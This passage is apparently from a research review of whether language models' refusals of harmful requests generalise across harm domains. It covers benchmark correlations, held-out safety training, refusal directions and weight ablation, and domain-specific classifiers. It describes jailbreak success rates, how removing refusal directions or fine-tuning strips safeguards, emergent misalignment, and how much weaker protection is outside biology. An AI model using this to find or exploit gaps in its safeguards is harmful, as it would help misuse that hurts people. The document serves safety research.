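
- R-Judge, which asks a model whether a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe
- InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads
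- AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps

The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, yet it was the worst at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, getting 4% of them right. AgentHarm counts a harmful task that the agent attempts and fails as safe, so a model can score well partly because it is incompetent.

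These three tests target different behaviors, so there was little reason to expect them to agree. The same audit contains a fairer test of the ranking claim, using two benchmarks that both measure compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm in tasks and StrongREJECT in chat. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm scores with safety on 50 StrongREJECT prompts, each under three known jailbreaks. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72. With only 19 models, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably real but could be weak or nearly perfect.

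The audit also shows that small samples can mislead. Across the first seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge scores appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Stronger agreement within one benchmark

Comparing categories within one benchmark avoids many of these complications, because the requests share a format and a judge. Stewart and colleagues did this for the HELM version of HarmBench. They fitted statistical models with one trait and with several, then measured how well each predicted held-out responses.

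Models with several traits predicted responses better than the best one-trait model. The one-trait model had a log-loss, the usual measure of prediction error, of 0.322 (lower is better). A model with separate traits for short direct requests, requests with added context, and copyright requests had a log-loss of 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the response that actually occurred rose from about 72% to 77%. A model with seven traits, one for each HarmBench domain, did about as well as the three-trait model.

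Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends heavily on whether it memorized the lyric, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Stewart and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the copyright items. Using separate traits for direct and contextual requests still improved predictions in every test, but only slightly. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, and the typical probability assigned to the actual response rose by about one percentage point.

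The correlations between domains are the most useful numbers for the ranking claim. Copyright correlated with the other domains at between 0.34 and 0.64. The other domains, which include cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm, often correlated with each other at between about 0.65 and 0.85. The team correctly concludes that HarmBench does not measure a single attribute, but models can rank in a similar order on two distinct traits. A correlation of 0.75 is too high to dismiss, so these results partly support the ranking claim.

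Cyber misuse also calls for particular caution. Stewart and colleagues found 13 requests to which OpenAI and Anthropic models responded differently even when they had the same estimated level of a single overall trait. When the team scored each domain separately, only two of these differences remained, both in cybercrime. They may come from the developers' choices about which security questions to allow, though the analysis can't establish the cause.

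Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found even more agreement. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a dataset that covers 18 categories of harm in ten languages, and used one language model to grade every response. The first factor's eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation that factor accounts for, was 7.37 times the second's. The team treats a ratio above 3 as enough to use a single trait. On another dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

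They interpret the first result as showing that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. The scores alone can't show that, since two separate mechanisms would also produce correlated scores if careful developers trained both and careless developers trained neither. The 61 configurations also come from only 16 base models run with different settings, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

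### Why the studies disagree

The differences between these results are easier to understand with the designs side by side.

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | 18 harm categories in one dataset | one language-model judge | one main factor |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | domains of HarmBench | the same two judges throughout | often 0.65 to 0.85 without copyright |
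| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | eight benchmarks | each benchmark's own method | 0.89 for the closest pair of refusal lists, but at least two factors |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks | each benchmark's own method | weak or negative for many refusal pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | agent benchmarks with different tasks | each benchmark's own method | median of 0.22 |

Scores for different categories of harm agree most when the requests come from one dataset and the same judges grade all of them. Some of that agreement is real, but a judge that consistently misgrades one model's style of refusal can lower that model's score in every category at once, which makes the categories look more closely related than they are. The low figures understate the relationship, because they often compare tasks that differ in more than the type of harm. The correct figure for plain requests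 about a new kind of harm is probably somewhere in between.

Correlations between safety scores also depend on which models are tested. They are higher when the models differ widely, because different tests are likely to rank a well-protected model above an unprotected one. In the HarmBench analysis, closed models had an average score of 0.776 and open ones 0.507. In the MultiJail data, most families gave unsafe responses between 2% and 12% of the time, while some Grok configurations reached 28%. One family with loose safeguards can account for much of a common factor if it does badly in every category.

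General ability could also explain why safety tests agree. According to Desai and colleagues, an influential earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore present progress on ability as progress on safety. The newer work finds this pattern mainly for tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior. Ability seems less important for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between general knowledge and safety under jailbreaks among 21 models, though it was 0.34 in a larger group of 41. If ability doesn't explain why some models refuse more than others, the most likely explanation is developers' choices about training and filtering, which they can make separately for each domain.

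### What a correlation of 0.75 predicts

Suppose the correlation between a general list and another domain is 0.75, the middle of the range for HarmBench. Put both scores on a scale where the average model is at 0 and one standard deviation is 1. If the relationship is linear and the scores are roughly normal, the best prediction for a model's score y on the other domain, given its score x on the list, is

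predicted y = r × x,

and the standard deviation of the prediction error is √(1 − r²).

A model 1.5 standard deviations above average on the list has a predicted score of 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.1, on the other domain. The prediction is closer to average than the list score because part of any very good score comes from things that don't carry over. The prediction error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5625), or 0.66, so the 95% range is 1.1 plus or minus 1.3, from about −0.2 to 2.4. The model is probably well above average on the other domain, but it could be anywhere from slightly below average to the best in the group.

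The ranking claim is about pairs of models, so it helps to turn the correlation into a probability. For two models picked at random from the group, the chance that the better one on the list is also better on the other domain is

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

With r = 0.75, choosing by the list would be right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, but it would still be wrong in about one case out of four. Across the HarmBench range, it would be right between 72% (r = 0.65) and 82% (r = 0.85) of the time.

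These correlations are also between estimated traits, after the statistical model has allowed for noise in individual responses. Actual scores contain that noise, so they are worse predictors. Suppose real differences between models account for 90% of the variance in one score and 80% in the other. A correlation of 0.75 between the traits then becomes 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.64, between the scores. A test with six biology requests would be much noisier than either score in this example.

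A larger problem is that people rarely choose from the whole range of models. A company comparing leading systems has usually already ruled out the poorly protected ones. In the data Spagliardi and colleagues used, 19 of 77 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench. Within such a group, the list scores vary much less, but what the list doesn't measure may vary as much as it does across all models.

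The effect is simple to calculate. Let u be the standard deviation of list scores among the models being compared, as a fraction of the original. The part of the other score that the list predicts now has a variance of r²u², while the variance of the error is still 1 − r². The correlation within the smaller group is

r′ = ru ÷ √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

If the models have only 0.4 of the original spread, then ru is 0.3, r²u² is 0.09, and r′ is 0.3 ÷ √0.5275, or about 0.41. The chance of ordering two of these models correctly falls from 77% to 63%, even though the relationship between the two domains hasn't changed. So a list that easily separates an open model with no safeguards from a leading commercial system is of limited use for choosing between two leading systems.

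### Expert biological and cyber requests

The most direct test would be to measure many models' attack success rates on a general list and on expert biological or cyber requests, then correlate the two. No published study appears to have done this. Developers or government testers may have the data, but the public evidence for the ranking claim in catastrophic domains is indirect.

HarmBench's chemical and biological category helps somewhat, but its requests include ones about recreational drugs and are not expert-level. Marshall and colleagues come closer for biology, using requests written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single dimension, essentially how often a model refuses, accounted for 61% of the variance across all 542 prompts. The second dimension accounted for 10% and mostly reflected whether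 a model refuses conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Stricter models generally refused almost everything that looser models refused, although two of xAI's Grok models were exceptions.

Within biology, there does seem to be something like a common trait of strictness, but a model that ranks first in a domain can still have a gap in its protection that nearly all other models share. Most of the 52 models answered every request on one theme, which the team keeps secret for safety reasons. That theme also accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests that each of the four strictest models answered.

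It is less clear what a general list would add. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HarmBench in the HELM results, but it refused 73.4% of the biology requests, while the Claude 4.5 models other than the small Haiku refused just over 90%. One pair of models proves very little, and the tests ran at different times with different judges. But one would expect reversals like this among models that all score near the top of the general list.

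Dedicated safeguards make such reversals more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous biology requests, less than half the rate of the larger models in its family, because Anthropic concentrates its strongest biological protections on its most capable models. A trait that comes from general refusal training wouldn't capture that decision. The gap may be sensible, since a less capable model can help less with dangerous work.

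Refusal scores are also only loosely related to how harmful the responses are. Across the models in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the correlation between refusal rate and predicted harm was −0.05, even though the five models that refused more than 90% of requests had a mean predicted harm rate of 0.34%, compared with 15.93% for the others. Even if scores on a general list perfectly predicted biological refusals, they could therefore rank these models wrongly by danger.

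Researchers could run a first version of the missing test with fairly little work, which would give an estimate of the correlation in place of a guess. HELM already publishes results for every HarmBench item, and several of its models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also among the 52 tested on the biology requests. The overlap is small. Both sets of scores also come from requests without jailbreaks, so the result would not measure robustness to determined attackers.

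## How refusal spreads from trained harms to untrained ones

Correlations between benchmark scores can't show why a model that refuses one kind of harmful request also refuses another. To learn whether refusal spreads by itself, researchers have to experiment on individual models. They can train a model to refuse one kind of harmful request and test it on another, or change something inside the model and see which responses change.

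Whether refusal spreads to untrained harms matters because no developer can train on every dangerous request. If it doesn't spread, a good score on a general list is evidence only about the harms on that list.

### One notion of harm or many rules

In its simplest form, refusal training shows a model many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. From these examples, the model might learn to decline whenever an answer would help someone hurt people, which would cover harms it has never seen. Or it might learn a separate rule for each topic, such as bombs, stolen credit cards and racist jokes. Either way, it would refuse the same requests on those topics, so a benchmark that covers only those topics can't show which it learned.

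Safety training might teach a model to refuse anything that contains suspicious words, which would spread to new harms only when people describe them bluntly. It might make the model more cautious about everything, including harmless requests. Or it might bring out a character that the model already knew how to imitate. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this last idea, known as the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns about many kinds of people from the text it reads before safety training, and the later training mostly selects and refines one kind. A model that had taken on the character of a conscientious assistant would refuse harms that its safety training never mentioned, because such an assistant would refuse them.

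A model has to recognize that a request is harmful and then refuse it. It could use one mechanism for all refusals but a different one to recognize each kind of harm. Refusal would then spread to a new kind of harm only if the model recognized it as harmful.

### Training on harassment, testing on chemistry and biology

Del Pinal and colleagues tested generalization directly with a held-out category, a kind of harm left out of training. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, to follow instructions without any safety training. They then gave it 240 HarmBench requests, excluding the copyright ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge five responses to each. The model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time overall and 97.6% on chemical and biological requests.

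Next, the team created safety examples using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises answers according to a written set of principles. The instruction-following model first answered a harmful request. A larger model then criticized and rewrote the answer over three rounds, and the team paired the final version with the original request. They did this with four sets of principles, based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (duties and prohibitions), virtue ethics, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans.

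Each model's training set contained 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. For the "broad" models, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm, including weapons. For one set of "narrow" models, all 500 concerned harassment and bullying. Two language models checked 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the team removed.

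The table gives the share of responses that were harmful. The last column is a calculation from these figures, explained below.

| Principles | Harassment, after harassment-only training | Chemical and biological, after harassment-only training | Chemical and biological, after broad training | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 1.0% | 44.3% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Subordination | 17.1% | 44.3% | 10.5% | 61% |
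| Consequentialism | 2.9% | 31.9% | 13.8% | 78% |
| Deontology | 3.8% | 36.7% | 7.6% | 68% |

Training on harassment alone cut harmful answers about chemistry and biology from 97.6% to between 32% and 44%. To see how large this effect is, compare it with what the same amount of broad training achieved:

share of the gain = (h_none − h_narrow) ÷ (h_none − h_broad),

where each h is the harm rate on chemical and biological requests after no safety training, narrow training or broad training. For virtue ethics, this is (97.6 − 44.3) ÷ (97.6 − 8.6), or 60%. Across the four sets of principles, harassment examples produced between 60% and 78% of the improvement that broad examples did. If models learned a separate rule for each topic, the figure should have been close to zero.

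The same numbers are strong evidence against the level claim, which holds that failure rates on listed and unlisted harms are about equal. A test on harassment alone would have found one harmful response out of 105 from the virtue-ethics model, but the model failed on about 44% of chemical and biological requests. Harassment-only training also left two to five times as many failures on these requests as broad training did.

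The ranking of the four models also changed. The virtue-ethics model did best on harassment but tied for worst on chemistry and biology. This could easily be chance, since there are only four models and few requests. The paper gives the number of chemical and biological requests as 42 in one place and 100 in another, and the percentages fit 42. With 42 requests, the margin of error on each rate could be as much as 15 points in either direction. That could explain the differences between the four sets of principles, but not the drop from 97.6%.

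The chemistry and biology category had the highest or second-highest harm rate of the six HarmBench categories for every harassment-trained model. Cybercrime was usually next, at 24% to 39%. The harassment examples helped more with general illegal activity, where harm rates were 12% to 22%. So in this experiment, the categories closest to catastrophic domains were among those where refusal transferred least. But the chemistry and biology tests include a question about where to buy party drugs, so the result is weak evidence about engineered pathogens.

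Del Pinal and colleagues also trained four models only on requests about illegal activity. These models gave harmful answers to 5% to 14% of the chemical and biological requests, about as few as the broad models. But the training examples may well have included requests about drugs or weapons, because the team had screened them only for misinformation, so this result doesn't show stronger transfer than the broad models did. On misinformation, which was held out of training, harm rates fell from 90.7% to between 13% and 29%.

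The experiment also offers some support for the idea that training selects a character, because 500 examples about harassment changed what the models said about morality in general. The team asked each model whether it would endorse various statements about ethics. Before safety training, the model's answers favored utilitarianism on 61% of the relevant statements and deontology on 63%. After training on consequentialist answers about harassment, the figures were 84% and 32%. After training on deontological answers to the same requests, they were 35% and 96%.

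A simpler explanation for part of this is that the models may have picked up and repeated vocabulary from the training answers, which explained why harassment is wrong in the language of each theory. Those explanations might also have helped refusal spread, since a reason for not hurting a coworker applies to many other harms. The experiment had no group trained on short, unexplained refusals, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Harm rates alone also don't show whether the models recognized more kinds of harm or just became more cautious.

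### Broad and narrow training categories

An older experiment suggests that the amount of transfer depends on which harms a developer starts with. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down once it begins to produce harmful text, rather than teaching it to refuse. The full version reduced the average attack success rate against Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nine of which were attacks.

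To study generalization, the team divided its training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on every category under six attacks. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training data. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, improved resistance in other categories more than training on cybercrime did.

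This fits the results from Mistral-7B, where training on examples about illegal activity carried over to chemistry and biology better than training on examples about harassment. It isn't clear how much of this is true generalization, because a broad category contains many kinds of requests, and some of them probably resemble requests in the test category. Either way, a developer who trains on a wide range of harms is more likely to include something similar to a new one, and real refusal training is much broader than 500 examples about bullying.

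Even after extensive training, leading models perform unevenly across categories. *aiXamine* (2026), which evaluates many models on safety and security, measured the gap between each model's best and worst category within a test. The gap averaged 16.8 points for its safety alignment tests and 47 points for resistance to jailbreaks. *aiXamine* compares this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones. That is plausible, but differences in developers' policies or in the difficulty of the requests could also explain the gaps.

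### When refusals disappear together

Losses of refusal also spread from one domain to others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that training two small models to comply with requests in one domain often weakened their refusals in others. The effect spread widely when the training targeted a general safety category and much less widely when it targeted cybersecurity. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that compliance trained in a single category of harm spread to nearly all the others.

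A company that adapts a model to refuse less in one legitimate field, such as medicine or security testing, may weaken its refusals in other fields without noticing. Mushtaq and colleagues restored much of the refusal behavior their models had lost by adding examples of proper refusals from the affected domains to the training data.

Losses, though, are weaker evidence than gains that refusing listed harms predicts refusing unlisted ones. Losses suggest that refusals in different domains rely on something in common, because damaging a shared part can disable everything that relies on it. But sharing a part doesn't imply that more training in one domain would improve refusals in another.

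Mushtaq and colleagues also examined how the models represented each domain before changing them. Domains with similar representations tended to lose refusals together. Cybersecurity overlapped mainly with the general safety category, which overlapped with almost every domain. This is only a correlation across a handful of domains, but it suggests that a model's internal representations could help predict where refusal will spread.

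### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often find that moving the point in a particular direction has a recognizable effect on what the model writes.

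In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal works like this. The calculation is simple:

refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests.

Adding this direction to a model's activations can make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model answer harmful ones. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) notes that the original work covered 13 models but reported only total refusals, not refusals by domain.

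If every refusal depended on one direction, a model would at least not need to learn how to refuse each new kind of harm. Later work has complicated this idea. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

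The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma-2-9B, it was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest.

It is hard to say whether 0.5 is high or low. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.5 looks like considerable overlap. But the team measured ten of the eleven directions from the same set of harmless prompts, which builds in some similarity. If harmless prompts and two kinds of refusal were three points, all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless point would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though the two kinds of refusal were no closer to each other than to harmless prompts.

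Intervention experiments provide better evidence. Joad and colleagues added each of the eleven directions to the model's activations and tested it on 200 prompts. All eleven had about the same effect, which the team compares to turning a single control knob. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

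When the team removed the direction derived from general safety prompts, refusals of harmful requests collapsed in the other safety categories too, but the model still refused between 30% and 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The team also examined the activations more closely and found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with many specialized ones.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar result when they compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions say. Gemma-2-9B refuses both, but its refusal directions for the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Suppressing features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing features associated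 with questions about the model had roughly the opposite effect. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the original refusal direction is a mixture of parts. They used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

On balance, this work supports a shared mechanism for the harms that benchmarks usually list. The clearest separations are between refusing harmful requests and declining for other reasons, rather than between kinds of harm. However, adding a direction shows only that a certain change is enough to cause a refusal, not that a request about a new kind of harm would cause that change by itself.

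### Weights that several harms share

A model's activations change with every request, but its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one layer's activations into the next, stay the same after training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models need to produce harmful text. They compare this to studying the brain through injuries, by seeing which abilities disappear when a small part is removed.

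They first collected harmful responses from versions of the models that no longer refused. For each weight W, they then calculated

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the responses. L is the loss, which is high when the model considers the harmful response unlikely, and ∂L/∂W is how quickly the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I(W). For example, if W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, then I(W) is −0.1. Removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response roughly 10% less likely.

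The team set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. This affected about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The three main models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then produced much less harmful text under a range of jailbreaks. They mostly kept their general abilities, but they became worse at following instructions and refused too often.

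To test whether a model uses the same weights for different harms, the team selected weights using one category of harm, removed them, and measured harmful output in another. The five categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. The team excluded requests that fit both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when going from malware to privacy. Removing the weights for any one category substantially reduced harmful output in the others. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, while the overlap between the weights for a harmful category and those for trivia questions was close to zero.

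This is some of the best evidence that models treat different harms as related. The researchers removed weights from the model and measured the effect, and they ruled out the possibility that removing any similar set of weights would do the same. The relationship also seems to come partly from safety training. Across checkpoints of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, the harmful-output weights gradually became separable from the rest. The separation was clearest after developers trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. It was also stronger in larger models.

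However, Orgad and colleagues removed weights used to produce harmful text, not those used to refuse. They found that a model could lose much of its ability to write harmful responses and still refuse, recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers. It could also lose its refusals and still write harmful responses. A high refusal score therefore isn't direct evidence about the weights that produce harmful text.

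The shared weights also account for only part of the models' ability to produce harmful output. Under one jailbreak that uses very long prompts, removing these weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness score only from 0.43 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest Qwen model's score fell from 0.24 to 0.01. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability, so the models had kept much of the underlying knowledge.

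Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained on dangerous medical advice may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing weights identified from one kind of bad advice often helped prevent this spread from another kind, but removing the weights for harmful responses did not. So even if several harms share a mechanism, no single mechanism controls all bad behavior.

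### What remains after subtracting general harm

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what different harms have in common from what is specific to each. They studied three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using eleven categories ranging from malware and child abuse to personal financial advice.

For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of requests that were alike except for the harm. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. The average difference in activations within the pairs gives a direction for the category, v_c. Doing the same with pairs from all eleven categories gives a direction for general harm, v_g. The team then removed the general part from each category's direction:

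ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g.

Here v̂_g is the general harm direction scaled to a length of 1, and the dot product v_c · v̂_g measures how far v_c extends along it. The remainder, ṽ_c, is called the category residual. For example, suppose v̂_g is (1, 0) and v_c is (3, 4). The dot product is 3, so the residual is (3, 4) − (3, 0), or (0, 4). The residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction and contains only what distinguishes the category.

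If models had a single notion of harm, the residuals should represent only topics, such as computers or money. The team tested this by adding each residual to a model's activations while it processed a harmless instruction, and prompting the model to judge whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence greatly raised the rate of yes answers. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect.

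Some harms seem to have their own signal in addition to the general one, while for others the general signal captures nearly everything. Malware is in the second group, which may be encouraging, since refusal should spread more easily to a harm that a model detects mainly through a general signal. Physical harm, which includes weapon making and handling hazardous materials, is in between. None of the eleven categories is specifically about chemical or biological weapons.

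The order of the categories was very similar in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The order was less similar when based on how often the residuals made a model refuse a harmless instruction, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate and harassment increased judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity increased judgments of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

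A possible explanation is that models learn to recognize harm largely from similar training text, and learn when to refuse from their developers, who make different choices. Park and colleagues didn't test this, but their results do show that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it.

They also found that the category signals feed into the general one. Each residual is perpendicular to general harm at the layer where the team added it, but in most cases it moved the activations towards general harm in later layers, and the effect was larger than that of random perpendicular directions. This suggests a structure between one notion of harm and many rules, in which partly separate ways of recognizing harm lead to a common signal.

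The experiment included only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so the directions describe harms that the models already recognized. This limits what the results show about unlisted harms, where the important cases are requests that a model answers because it doesn't recognize the danger.

### Weighing the two sides

Hadetskyi and colleagues found that a model can lose its refusals in cybersecurity while keeping much of its refusal in other domains, although this was rare among the 24 open models they studied. This is evidence against a single mechanism for all refusals. Even if domains share a mechanism, a model that loses refusal in one won't necessarily lose it in the others.

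The evidence for some transfer is strong. Safety training on harassment alone greatly reduced harmful answers about chemistry and biology, models that stop refusing one kind of harm often stop refusing others, and several kinds of harm share both activation directions and weights. A model that had learned only a separate rule for each topic wouldn't behave like this. It is reasonable to expect a model that refuses a wide range of listed harms to refuse many unlisted ones too, and more of them than a model without safety training would.

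How many untrained harms a model refuses depends mainly on whether it recognizes them as harmful. If different harms produce a common signal and a common way of refusing, the model will refuse a new kind of request only if something in it registers as harmful. A request for a bomb almost certainly will, but a technical question about growing a virus might look like ordinary laboratory work, and then the model would have no reason to refuse, however well it refuses requests it recognizes as harmful.

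The experiments mostly avoided this difficulty because they used requests whose harm is obvious from the wording. That could exaggerate the transfer they measured. Golchin and Wetter found that HarmBench requests often state bad intent openly, and the harassment examples may do the same. A model that learned to react to such language would improve on both without learning anything about chemistry. Few of the experiments used requests that only a specialist would think to make.

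These results also may not hold for larger models. Apart from the work by Arditi and colleagues and by Hadetskyi and colleagues, none of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used models with seven to nine billion. Leading commercial models are much more capable and may be better at recognizing harm in general. The finding that harmful-output weights become more separable in larger models is some evidence for this. But a more capable model can also answer more of the questions it fails to recognize as dangerous.

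A harm that a benchmark leaves out may still have been covered in a model's training. A general list may omit biological weapons, for example, but developers of leading models know about the danger and train for it directly. When those models refuse requests about biology, the refusals probably come more from that training, and from separate classifiers, than from refusal that spread from fraud or harassment. The held-out experiments are a better guide to dangers that nobody has prepared for, or to models whose developers did only general safety training.

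For a model of the second kind, the figures from Mistral-7B are a useful warning, although they may not hold for other models. Transfer removed more than half of the harmful answers about chemistry and biology but still left a failure rate of at least 32%. That would be an achievement for most everyday harms, but it would provide very little protection against someone seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

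A better experiment would use a much larger model and give it broad safety training with everything about biology removed. Researchers could use requests written by biologists to compare it with an otherwise identical model that received the full training. The difference would show how much of a model's refusal on biology comes from general training and how much depends on developers having anticipated biology. A developer would have to run this experiment privately, since it means deliberately building a model with a gap in its safeguards.

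## How protection differs by domain in the same model

Developers of leading commercial models supplement refusal training with safeguards against particular dangers, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks. These safeguards can make a model fail far less often in one domain than in another. The level claim, that failure rates on listed and unlisted harms are about equal, therefore needs checking in each domain separately on deployed systems.

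### How a domain-specific classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of such safeguards. They are named after a constitution, a written definition of the harm that lists the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For example, a recipe for mustard gas would be blocked and a recipe for mustard would be allowed. Constitutional AI, despite the similar name, is a way of training the main model itself.

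A language model uses the constitution to write many examples of harmful and harmless requests and responses. The developer enlarges this set by translating the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains classifiers to tell harmful from harmless. The harmless examples matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might also block chemistry homework.

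One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the response as the model writes it. If either classifier's score passes a set threshold, the system stops the exchange. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each response together with the conversation that led to it, since a response can look harmless out of context. It also uses less compute, because a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activations checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary production traffic.

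A short calculation shows how much difference a classifier can make between domains. For a given jailbreak, let q be the share of requests in a domain that the trained model would answer, and let m be the share of those answers that the classifiers fail to stop. The attack success rate of the whole system in that domain is

r = q × m.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to answer 60% of harmful requests in both biology and fraud. If the biology classifiers miss 2% of the harmful biology answers, 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2%, of harmful biology requests still get an answer. The same classifiers aren't designed to detect fraud, so they miss nearly all the harmful fraud answers and the rate there stays near 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one component can create a fiftyfold gap in a model whose training treats the two domains alike.

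A classifier protects only against the harms its constitution defines. A weapons classifier's training doesn't mark fraudulent emails as harmful, and some of its harmless examples may resemble them. Refusal training, by contrast, partly generalizes to harms the developer never trained on. Classifier designers try to prevent such generalization because it would block users whose requests have nothing to do with weapons.

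The definition can also be narrower than the name of the domain suggests. SecureBio sorts the 542 biology prompts in its BioTIER benchmark into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which it thinks developers should restrict; risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss; and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. A classifier written for the first tier would allow second-tier prompts by design. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the user is a verified scientist.

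### Biological misuse compared with other harms

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains some of the clearest evidence on the level claim. The institute, a government research organization, works with leading developers to test their safeguards. It measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets a model to provide forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. At the time of the report, the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

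In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to the developer's dedicated investment in protecting against a fairly narrow set of biological requests.

Safeguards have improved just as unevenly over time. The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Progress was much more limited outside biological misuse, and in some other systems. The biology results for these two models could therefore overstate how quickly safeguards are improving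 against other harms.

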